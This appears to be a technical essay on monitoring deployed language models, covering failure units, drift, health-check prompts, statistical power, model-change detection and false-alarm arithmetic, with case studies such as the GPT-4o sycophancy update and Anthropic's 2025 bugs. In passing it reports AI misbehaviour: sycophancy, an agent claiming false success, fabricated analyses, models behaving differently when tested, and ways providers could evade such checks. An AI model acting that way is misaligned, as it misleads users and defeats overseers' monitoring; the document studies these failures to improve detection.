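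The third premise, that a failure lasts until repair, does not hold for a single wrong answer, which is complete as soon as the model has sent it. Longer failures can also end without repair. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the serious incidents it analysed in depth, 19.7% resolved themselves. For some of these, the recorded end is only the time at which the monitoring system stopped detecting anything abnormal.

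When each failure is a single output, the evaluator can ignore duration and count failures. For a longer decline, the evaluator needs to define the end in the same way as the onset. For example, the decline could end when the failure rate has stayed below the tolerance for a day. An alarm raised after the end should count as a miss, as it does when a process crashes and restarts before the monitor reacts.

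### Unusual input and wrong output

Most monitors need a baseline of healthy behaviour to compare with current behaviour. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary website with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop, and a monitor that compares new data with old raises an alarm, which would look the same for any of three causes. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have changed the mix of visitors, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the input.

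The underlying distinction is between two kinds of change. With X for the inputs and Y for the right answers,

feature drift: P(X_old) ≠ P(X_new)

concept drift: P(Y | X_old) ≠ P(Y | X_new).

Feature drift means people are asking different things, and it may do no harm. Concept drift means the right answer to the same question has changed, which usually makes the model worse. Concept drift is also harder to detect, because the monitor needs the right answers, which often arrive late or never. Leest and colleagues add that a failure confined to a small group of cases may not show in the overall figures.

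The same gap between change and failure appears with individual inputs. Many monitors look for inputs unlike the model's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should test monitors on whether they reject wrong outputs instead. They define the scope of a model f as

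D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

the set of inputs x for which the model's answer f(x) is the right answer Ω(x). A perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside this set and on none inside it. A detector of unusual input draws its line elsewhere, around the training data. It therefore raises alarms on unusual inputs that the model handles correctly and misses errors on ordinary ones.

One of their examples shows how large the difference can be. An image classifier, a model that names the object in a picture, was right on 93.7% of ordinary test photographs and on 80.4% of the same photographs after the researchers moderately brightened them. Given 1,000 photographs of each kind, a monitor that separates the two perfectly would raise an alarm on all 1,000 brightened ones. The classifier would be wrong on 196 of those, so the monitor's precision as an error detector would be about 20%. The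 monitor would also miss the classifier's 63 errors on ordinary photographs, so it would detect 76% of all errors.

Guérin and colleagues repeated this comparison with 27 sets of unusual images and two types of classifier, using the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unusual input. When the unusual images showed objects outside the classifier's categories, every answer on them was wrong, but the detector's median detection rate for errors was still below 93% because it did not flag errors on ordinary images. It missed more errors when the researchers altered the images or attacked the classifier. They also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were tested on detecting errors or unusual input. Outside-the-Box had the highest detection rate for errors, but not for unusual input.

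The models here are image classifiers, and each picture has one right label. The definition of scope does not fit a language model, because f(x) may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The set has to be replaced with a probability of error for each prompt. The main finding should still hold, since a common question can easily have a high probability of error and an unusual one a low probability.

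A monitor is sometimes right to reject an input even if the model's answer would have been correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The paper separates three targets for a monitor: operating conditions the system was not designed for, inputs unlike the training data, and abnormal behaviour of the model itself. If the design excludes landing in dense fog, an alarm in dense fog is correct even when the model finds the runway. An evaluator therefore has to specify which target an alarm concerns before deciding whether it was false.

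Some evidence suggests that monitors raise false alarms in practice when their definition of normal behaviour doesn't suit the system. At Microsoft, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. (In the outcome table, this is one minus precision, not the false positive rate.) Chen, Yan and colleagues blame overly sensitive monitors, and note that many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for other services. But nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so their immaturity may explain part of the difference.

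The fourth premise is therefore safe to assume only for a limited time. A report of a false positive rate should state when and on what traffic the rate was measured, and the operator has to measure it again when the model or its users change.

### Monitors that affect what they watch

Monitors write text that a language model may later read. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes two accidents that resulted from this in a personal assistant that Wu runs on a single Mac and uses through chat apps. In the first, the system stored a monitor's alert in the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to give a system program access to the whole disk.

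In the second accident, the agent handled an alert and then wrote "task complete" notes into HEARTBEAT.md, a file reserved by the system. If that file contained any text, the system instructed the model to reply with only an acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. Another program removed these acknowledgements from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

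The GPT-4o update shows a slower version of the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. Before launch, it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, among other measures, so training had pushed the model towards what the test measured. OpenAI thinks that rewarding these ratings probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but it calls this an early assessment and suspects that several changes acted together.

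Before launch, users in the trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked fine. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A failure is a departure from what the system was supposed to deliver. OpenAI's sycophantic update was a failure by this definition because the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Users had rated the update well, but their ratings did not measure whether it followed the Model Spec. Without the Model Spec, people could reasonably disagree about whether the update failed or merely had a different tone.

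To help the fifth premise hold, the operator can separate the monitor from the model and keep at least one measure of quality out of training. Wu separated them by stripping alerts from the chat history and blocking the agent from writing to reserved files. To check whether the monitor still influences the model, the operator can switch it off for a random share of the traffic and have people review outputs from both groups. If the failure rates differ, the monitor's reliability figures apply only to the setup in which they were measured. A model that recognizes a test and behaves differently is harder to handle, because switching off the monitor may not remove the cue.

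### Three units of failure

The repairs so far come down to saying what one failure is. For a deployed model there are three useful units:

| Unit | It has failed when | Onset | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | the output breaks a rule set in advance | the first wrong token, or delivery | detection rate and false positive rate per output |
| Agent run | the required result is missing at the end, whatever the agent reports | a named step, or the end of the run | the same rates per run, and delay in steps |
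| Period of degraded quality | the failure rate stays above a tolerance for a stated time | the moment it rises above the tolerance | detection delay, mean time between false alarms |

A monitor can do well on one unit, such as a single response, and badly on another, such as a whole run. The hypothetical monitor from the outcome table raises an alarm on 80% of faulty responses and 1% of healthy ones. If an operator applies it to every step of a 50-step agent run, and the steps are independent, a healthy run has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The detection rate for a run with one faulty step rises to 88%, but only because a false alarm on any other step also counts as a detection.

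For longer declines, the number of alarms per day matters more than any single alarm. If the assistant service's faulty responses double from 100 to 200 a day, the monitor's daily alarms rise from 1,079 to about 1,158. Chance typically moves that total by about 33 from day to day, so the increase is suggestive after one day and clear after a week. However, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.08% would add as many alarms without any decline in quality. A monitor that is good enough for single outputs can therefore mislead about a longer period if the system's healthy behaviour changes.

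A monitor can also be nearly useless for finding individual errors but still reveal a bad deployment. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm on only 10% of faulty responses and on 1% of healthy ones. In a system that produces 100,000 responses a day, if a bad deployment raises the share of faulty responses from 0.1% to 5%, the number of daily alarms rises from about 1,009 to 1,450, which is far outside the normal variation.

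A monitor that checks each output separately may be unable to tell when an agent reports success on a task it failed. If each step is acceptable by itself, the monitor would raise an alarm on 40% of these runs, the same rate as on healthy runs. The run as a whole has failed because the required result is missing. It would also have failed if the agent had admitted that it could not do the task, but the user would have known. To detect false success, a monitor has to compare the agent's report with the result.

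One of Wu's incidents shows that a system can produce a false report without a model. A weekly review job fell back on a simple text filter when its call to the model failed. The filter passed on leftover headings as if they were the review, and the job recorded in its status file that the model had written them. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

The GPT-4o update is an example of the third unit, because a single encouraging reply is hardly a failure and many users want one. A monitor that checked replies one at a time might have found little to report, but counting how often the model praised an obviously flawed plan before and after the update could have shown the change.

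### Twenty-two silent incidents

Wu's study covers all three units in one system over eight weeks. The system, an assistant running since early March 2026, had about 40 scheduled jobs and used models from eight providers. It had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 automated checks on its configuration and behaviour. Wu counted an incident if it reached the live system, went on for some time while every automated indicator stayed green, and ended in a full written analysis. Between 9 April and 2 June, 22 incidents qualified. Wu reports that they went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and that detection typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repair.

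Wu sorts them by how the error escaped notice:

- Differences between the development machine and the Mac that ran the system (1 incident, plus six smaller events). One such difference stopped a monitoring script for a week.
- Wrong assumptions in the code (4 incidents). One program identified the parts of a model's answer by counting lines. The model sometimes left out a line, and users then received a separator where the title should have been.
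- Errors that the software swallowed or stripped of their cause (5 incidents). An evening digest failed for two days with the message "502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was an exhausted free quota, but that information had disappeared on its way through three programs.
- Errors that a model turned into plausible text (4 incidents).
- Forgotten operational steps and diagnostic tools that did not work (8 incidents). This group includes the 60-day case, in which backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied access. It denied access to the diagnostic tools too, and the system recorded their empty output as normal.

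Wu considers only the fourth group new. In one case, a malformed character in text from the web broke a script's request to a model, and the server returned an error. The script wrote its error messages to the same channel as its data, so they filled the store that a second model was meant to search for connections between topics. The second model wrote a confident analysis of an invented "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Redirecting the error messages to a separate channel was enough to stop the failure.

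Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and compares it with gray failure, in which the user at least notices that something is wrong. In a fail-plausible system, the error becomes a normal-looking answer, so the user may not notice either.

A person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would. A model that reviewed the previous day's messages also found real problems, including a fabrication, but it once reported a complete message as truncated.

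The automated checks were much better at preventing repeat failures than at catching new ones. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would largely block the same kind of failure in 13. Of the earlier checks, 67 had never worked, because they ran an empty command and passed. Wu found this after months, when a new check failed to raise an alarm for a violation introduced deliberately to test it.

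The study has serious limits, and Wu acknowledges most of them. It covers one system on one computer. Wu and Anthropic's Claude, who operated the system, classified the incidents themselves, and no independent reviewer checked the categories. Claude also helped build the system and write the paper. The 70% figure is approximate and may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The collection includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so those that went unnoticed longest may be missing.

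Larger studies at Microsoft give different shares. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that automated monitoring detected about 74% of 156 serious incidents in a service that runs language models. In the earlier Microsoft data, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Chen, Yan and colleagues also found that in 14.5% of the serious incidents the service returned invalid output without an error, and that users often reported these incidents.

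Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their incidents. Wu included only failures that the automated indicators had missed, so people were bound to find a large share of them. Ranganathan and colleagues included only serious incidents, and about 74% of those produced a general server error, which a monitor can easily count. All three studies leave out the failures that nobody found, so none of these shares is a miss rate.

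## Health checks that send a model test prompts

A health check can catch some silent failures before a user reports them. Which ones it catches depends on how closely it examines the reply:

| Level | The check passes if | Faults that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the server replies | slow, garbled or wrong answers |
| 2 | the reply arrives within a time limit | garbled or wrong answers that arrive on time |
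| 3 | the reply is well formed, for example complete and in the expected language | fluent wrong answers |
| 4 | the answer is right | faults that the prompts do not touch, and declines too small to tell from chance |
| 5 | the distribution of answers matches a baseline | faults already in the baseline, and faults that the prompts do not touch |

A Kubernetes probe covers the first two levels. *Beyond Microservices* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in language model services, cites an analysis of 929 bugs in five inference engines, the programs that run a model. More than 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or a hang. A time limit would detect the hangs but not the wrong output.

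A third-level check could have caught the stray Thai characters in Anthropic's 2025 incident. It would not have helped with a case in *Ekka* (2026), in which an inference engine kept running and returned plausible but incorrect text. The developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found that the engine misused sliding window attention, a technique that limits how far back in the text the model looks.

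The fifth level differs from the fourth in more than strictness. A model that was already wrong when the operator recorded the baseline passes as long as it stays wrong in the same way. The check can also raise an alarm about a harmless change. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which tests models hosted by outside vendors, notes that a deviation from the reference does not mean worse performance on users' tasks.

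*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for systems that can answer, abstain, escalate to a person or authorize an action. After each update, the operator runs a fixed set of requests and calculates

D = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ],

where g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chose for request x. The statistic misses any change in what an answer says, because the outcome is still "answer". And if the system chooses its outcomes partly at random, D will be above zero even for two runs of the same version, so the operator should measure that figure first.

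### How many prompts a check needs

Suppose a model normally passes 90% of the prompts in a fourth-level check, the operator knows this baseline exactly, and a fall to 85% should raise an alarm. The operator accepts a false positive rate of 5% per run and wants a detection rate (the test's statistical power) of 80%.

With n independent prompts, chance alone gives the pass rate a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass rate. To limit false alarms to 5%, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations below 90%. To detect 80% of the falls, it has to be 0.84 standard deviations above 85%. Both conditions hold when

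n = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.90 − 0.85))² ≈ 252.

The check needs about 250 prompts and raises an alarm when the model gets about 217 or fewer right instead of the usual 225. If the operator runs it every hour without correcting for repeated testing, it causes an average of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day on a healthy model.

If the baseline is an estimate from one earlier run, each run needs about 540 prompts. Smaller declines take many more prompts to detect. A fall from 90% to 87% takes about 670, even with a known baseline.

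These figures are somewhat conservative for a fixed set of prompts. Suppose the model always passes 80% of the prompts and passes the other 20% half of the time. The average pass rate is still 90%, but results vary from run to run on only a fifth of the prompts, and the false positive rate at the same threshold is below 2%.

### A fault on one server in a hundred

The calculation assumes that the fault affects every prompt equally. Suppose instead that 100 servers share the traffic equally and one of them gets every answer wrong. The overall pass rate falls from 90% to 0.99 × 90% = 89.1%. On average, 2.5 of the 250 prompts reach the broken server, and in 8% of runs none of them does. The check raises an alarm in about 13% of runs, compared with 5% when every server is healthy. Detecting the fault 80% of the time would take about 7,000 prompts. If the bad server still got 85% of its answers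 right, detecting the fault that often would take more than two million.

Testing each server separately takes far fewer prompts, if the operator can address servers individually. Four prompts per server are enough to find the one that is always wrong. A healthy server gets all four wrong only once in 10,000 rounds, so 400 prompts cover all 100 servers with about a 1% chance of a false alarm. Detecting the milder fault still takes about 250 prompts per server, or 25,000 in all. At a 5% false positive rate per server, each round would produce about five false alarms. Customers usually cannot test servers separately, because the provider chooses which server answers them.

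### Anthropic's incidents of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, its written analysis of the incident, describes three bugs that overlapped:

| Fault | Began | Extent | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | from 4 September; on all platforms by 18 September |
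| Misconfigured servers produced stray characters | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so no single cause was apparent from the reports. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but the company did not immediately connect the increase to the change.

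User reports are also weak evidence by themselves. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, a blog post written during the incident, Willison says that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), the notice on its status page, that it had found the causes.

The routing was "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to get that user's follow-up requests too. Some people therefore had persistent trouble while others had none. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, an hourly health check that sent all its prompts in one sticky session would have reached the wrong servers about once in five days, and the next check would have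 looked normal. An operator used to 1.2 false alarms a day would probably have dismissed the result.

Anthropic writes that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". A modest test set could easily have missed the problem. For example, if a misrouted request had an 80% chance of a right answer instead of 90% (both figures are invented), the overall pass rate would still have been 88.4% in the worst hour, and the 250-prompt check would have had only about a 23% chance of raising an alarm. Engineers also could not easily look for examples in real conversations, because the company's privacy controls limit their access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback.

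After the incident, the company replaced its approximate method for finding the most probable tokens with an exact one and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It also announced continuous evaluations, which should help with routing faults in particular, but the arithmetic above still applies to them.

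The decline in Claude Code's quality in the spring of 2026 had other causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks, and restored the higher setting on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful. The company fixed the bug on 10 April. The third change was the 16 April instruction to the model to be less wordy.

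The API, the interface through which other programs use the model, was unaffected, so a health check that sent its prompts there would have correctly passed throughout. A check that went through Claude Code could have caught the second fault only by leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it. Two unrelated experiments also made that fault hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. The wordiness instruction had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic measured its harm only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt to see what each one did. One of those evaluations showed the 3% drop. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

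### Testing whether the served model has changed

Customers of an API do not know what the provider has deployed. The provider may have quantized the model (stored its numbers at lower precision to save money) or fine-tuned it (trained it further). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a fifth-level check for such changes. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference, such as the published model or the same API a month ago, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

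The test works as follows:

1. For two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token. This is their similarity.
2. Calculate the average similarity within the reference answers, within the API's answers, and between the two groups.
3. Add the two "within" averages and subtract twice the "between" average. The result is close to zero if the distributions are the same.
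4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate. If the original result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference at a false positive rate of 5%.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, again 250 requests, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. At the 1% false positive rate the researchers used, chance alone would produce well under one such result on average. The paper discloses that one of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed.

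A measured difference may not matter to users. On a set of coding problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the model is the original. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to resellers of well-known models, cautions that the test covers only the samples evaluated.

Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the server processes each request alongside those of other users. The method therefore averages ten samples for each token and compares the averages with earlier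 ones.

One study made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models to compare methods. It reports the AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Prompts × samples in one test | AUC | Hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 25 × 10 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra questions from a benchmark | 100 × 10 | 0.878 | $332 |
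| Log-probability tracking | 1 × 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals of the last two overlap widely, so the method's clear advantage is its price. The AUC also does not measure how many false alarms the method causes at the threshold used in practice.

Chauvin and colleagues tested live services with a very strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints over more than four months. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change; two did not reply, and two declined to share details. The precision of these alarms and the number of changes the method missed are therefore unknown. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

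*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. On a border input, the first token varies because tiny numerical fluctuations decide the tie. Even a very small change to the model tends to break the tie, and then one of the two tokens stops appearing. The tester finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one first token.

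The test samples each of five border inputs three times. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so a single prompt would be a poor monitor. The probability of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%. In practice, the test averages the change over the prompts. It reached an AUC of 0.9 on a similar benchmark with nine models, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year.

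A 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of one Mistral model with another. Only changes that lasted at least four days counted, so the trial provides little evidence about short faults. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead accumulates evidence from a fixed prompt set over successive runs, using a statistic designed for checking results as they arrive.

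Faults that affect only some servers remain a problem for all these methods. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that tests designed to distinguish between models pool their observations to average out variation within a model. They therefore typically do not flag an endpoint that serves the same model in a new configuration.

### Recognisable prompts and live traffic

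A test prompt consisting of a single letter, sent every hour, is easy to recognise and unlike anything users ask. A dishonest provider could send such prompts to the original model and all other requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that providers can evade benchmark tests in this way, or by using the cheaper model for only a random share of requests. Operators checking their own services have less reason to worry about deception, but a cache might still return a stored answer to a familiar prompt. Engineers who tune the system until it passes a fixed set of prompts may also fail to improve its responses to other prompts.

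A test can use ordinary prompts instead. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 100 prompts at a time from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and sent each to the API once. They also generated 100 answers to each prompt with their own copy of the model, and ranked the API's answer among these by how unexpected its tokens were. If the API is running the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly.

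Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers coming from an altered model between none and all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For three models quantized to 4 bits, the average was between 39% and 64%. For two of the three 8-bit versions, it was about 5%, the same as the false positive rate. The average was at least 85% when the provider had secretly added instructions to ignore safety rules. They did not test a provider that knows the method. The method also needs a copy of the model, so outsiders can use it only for open models.

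They also measured how often the tests reported a difference when the same model ran on two types of graphics processor. Their own test did so in 6% to 9% of trials and Model Equality Testing in 8% to 14%, although both should have had a false positive rate of 5%. With one provider, Model Equality Testing reported a difference every time because the API left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

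An operator can also sample prompts from its live traffic. Because they come from users, these prompts are representative and cannot be told apart from ordinary requests. But they come without right answers, so the fourth level requires people or another model to grade the replies. For the fifth level, the operator can send the same prompts to a reference copy, so that it does not mistake a change in what users ask for a change in the model. Privacy rules may forbid reusing users' prompts, and replaying an agent's request could repeat its actions, such as sending an email. A fixed set is still useful for comparing versions over time, and *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a fixed set and a fresh one.

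Replaying a prompt will probably miss a single bad server, because the system routes the copy afresh. The operator can instead examine the answers that users received. *DiFR* (2025) compares these answers, token by token, with what a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same random seed, the number that determines the random draws. It distinguished 4-bit quantization from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but the provider has to synchronize the seeds. If the operator also records which server produced each answer, it can group the results by server and find the bad one without sending test prompts.

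## False alarms

An hourly health check with a 5% false positive rate raises 1.2 false alarms a day on a healthy model, and the chance that it raises at least one within a week is above 99.9%. People call all three of these figures the false alarm rate, although they measure different things:

- Per decision: the false positive rate, which together with the detection rate shows how well the monitor separates failures from healthy cases.
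- Per unit of time: the number of false alarms in a day or a month. Its inverse is the mean time between false alarms, which for a failure detector is the average mistake recurrence time. It determines how much work the false alarms cause.
- Over a whole period: the probability that the monitor raises at least one false alarm by a stated date, or ever. It matters most when one alarm triggers a drastic response, such as withdrawing a model.

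If a monitor makes n independent decisions a day on healthy cases, each with a false positive rate of f, it raises n × f false alarms a day on average. The probability of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − (1 − f)^n. In the table, the monitors that check every response run on the assistant service, which produces 99,900 healthy responses a day.

| Monitor | Per decision | Per day | At least one within a day |
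|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly health check | 5% | 1.2 | 71% |
| Check on every response | 1% | 999 | practically 100% |
| Check on every response, stricter threshold | 0.001% | 1 | 63% |

The health check has the highest false-alarm rate per decision, but it causes about as many false alarms a day as a monitor whose rate is 5,000 times lower.

A published "false alarm rate" may be none of the three. Intrusion detection systems examine network activity for signs of an attack. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on security analysts, reports that these systems often have false alarm rates above 95%. This figure only makes sense as the share of alarms that are false (one minus precision), because a system that flagged 95% of harmless traffic would be useless.

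### Is 1% low?

The assistant service produces 100 faulty responses a day. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of them, along with 999 healthy responses. Its precision is 90 / 1,089, or 8.3%, so there are about eleven false alarms for every correct alarm.

A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught all 100 faulty responses, its precision would be only 9.1%. To reach 50% with the original detection rate, the operator would have to bring the false positive rate down to 0.09%. The general formula, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, is

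precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When failures are rare, 1 − b is close to one and b is tiny, so f dominates the result.

This argument is well known in computer security from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999). The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test. The paper illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

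Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. If a detector catches both, its false positive rate has to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 0.1%, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, a fall in the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson therefore calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection.

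The inputs are assumptions, and Axelsson describes the probabilities as subjective. Different base rates give very different results, even for the same monitor. For a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| Share of responses that are faulty | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 83% |

The last row could describe the assistant service after a bad deployment. A monitor's precision rises when the system gets worse, so an operator who measures it during an incident will overestimate the monitor's precision on ordinary days.

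Whether 999 false alarms a day are too many also depends on what happens after each alarm. A false positive rate of 1% is low enough if the service automatically generates each flagged response again, since the false alarms then add about 1% to its computing costs. The same rate is much too high for manual review, because at two minutes per alarm, a day's 1,089 alarms would take 36 hours to review.

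The absence of an alarm can also look more informative than it is. Of the 98,911 responses that the monitor does not flag, 10 are faulty, so 99.99% are healthy, compared with 99.9% of all responses.

### High precision with little information

Precision can be high even when a monitor hardly distinguishes failures from successes, if most cases are failures. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for AI agents from a finite-state machine, in effect a map of which kinds of action followed one another in past runs. The monitor traces each new run on this map and applies rules that take into account how much the run loops and how many different states it has visited.

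One test used runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes problems in software. The monitor detected 95.5% of the failing runs with a precision of 85.9%, and on average it raised its alarm when the run was 32% complete. High precision and detection were easy to achieve in this test because 84.3% of the runs failed. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have a precision of 84.3% and a detection rate of 100%.

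Lift makes this visible. It is the precision divided by the base rate:

lift = 85.9% / 84.3% = 1.02.

Cho and colleagues report a lift of 1.02, which means that a flagged run was only 2% more likely to fail than a run chosen at random. They don't give a formula beside the figure, but dividing the failure rate among flagged runs by the failure rate among all runs reproduces it, and elsewhere in the paper they describe a lift as "over base rate".

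The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 84%. Of 1,000 such runs, 843 fail and 157 succeed. The monitor flags 805 of the failing runs, and for 85.9% of its alarms to be right, it must also flag about 132 of the successful ones. The paper proposes using the monitor to stop failing runs early and save computation. At this threshold, that would also stop about five out of every six runs that would have succeeded.

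Cho and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that the high failure rate dominates the F1 score, a combination of precision and the detection rate. Their monitor scores 0.904, and flagging every run scores 0.914. They cite the AUC instead, which was 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run, so the signal is weak but real. A stricter threshold makes better use of this signal. With a higher limit on looping, the monitor detected 38.9% of failing runs with a precision of 95.6%, which implies a false positive rate of about 10%.

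On other tasks, the lift was 1.27 for airline customer service and 0.95 for retail customer service, where flagged runs failed slightly less often than runs overall. On SWE-smith, another set of software tasks, the monitor detected every failure, but its precision was 16.0% and its lift was 1.00, the same as if it had flagged every run.

Lift can never exceed one divided by the base rate, so two monitors' lifts can be compared fairly only if both were tested at the same base rate. If 84.3% of runs fail, even a perfect monitor has a lift of only 1.19. The monitor on the assistant service has a lift of 83, even though its precision is only 8.3%.

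### Many tests every day

Operators often run one test for each input feature, each language or each server, and investigate if any of them raises an alarm. With 14 independent tests a day, each with a false positive rate of 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^14 = 51%.

In a month of 30 healthy days, about 15 would have an alarm. The number is lower if the tests tend to raise alarms together.

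The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. Here each test gets 5% / 14, or about 0.36%. This keeps the probability of any false alarm on a given day at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction makes each test less sensitive, so the health check that needed about 250 prompts to detect a fall from 90% to 85% would need about 490 at the corrected rate. The correction also covers only one day, so the probability of at least one false alarm over 30 days could still be nearly 80%. To keep it at 5% for the month, the operator would have to divide the 5% by the month's 420 tests.

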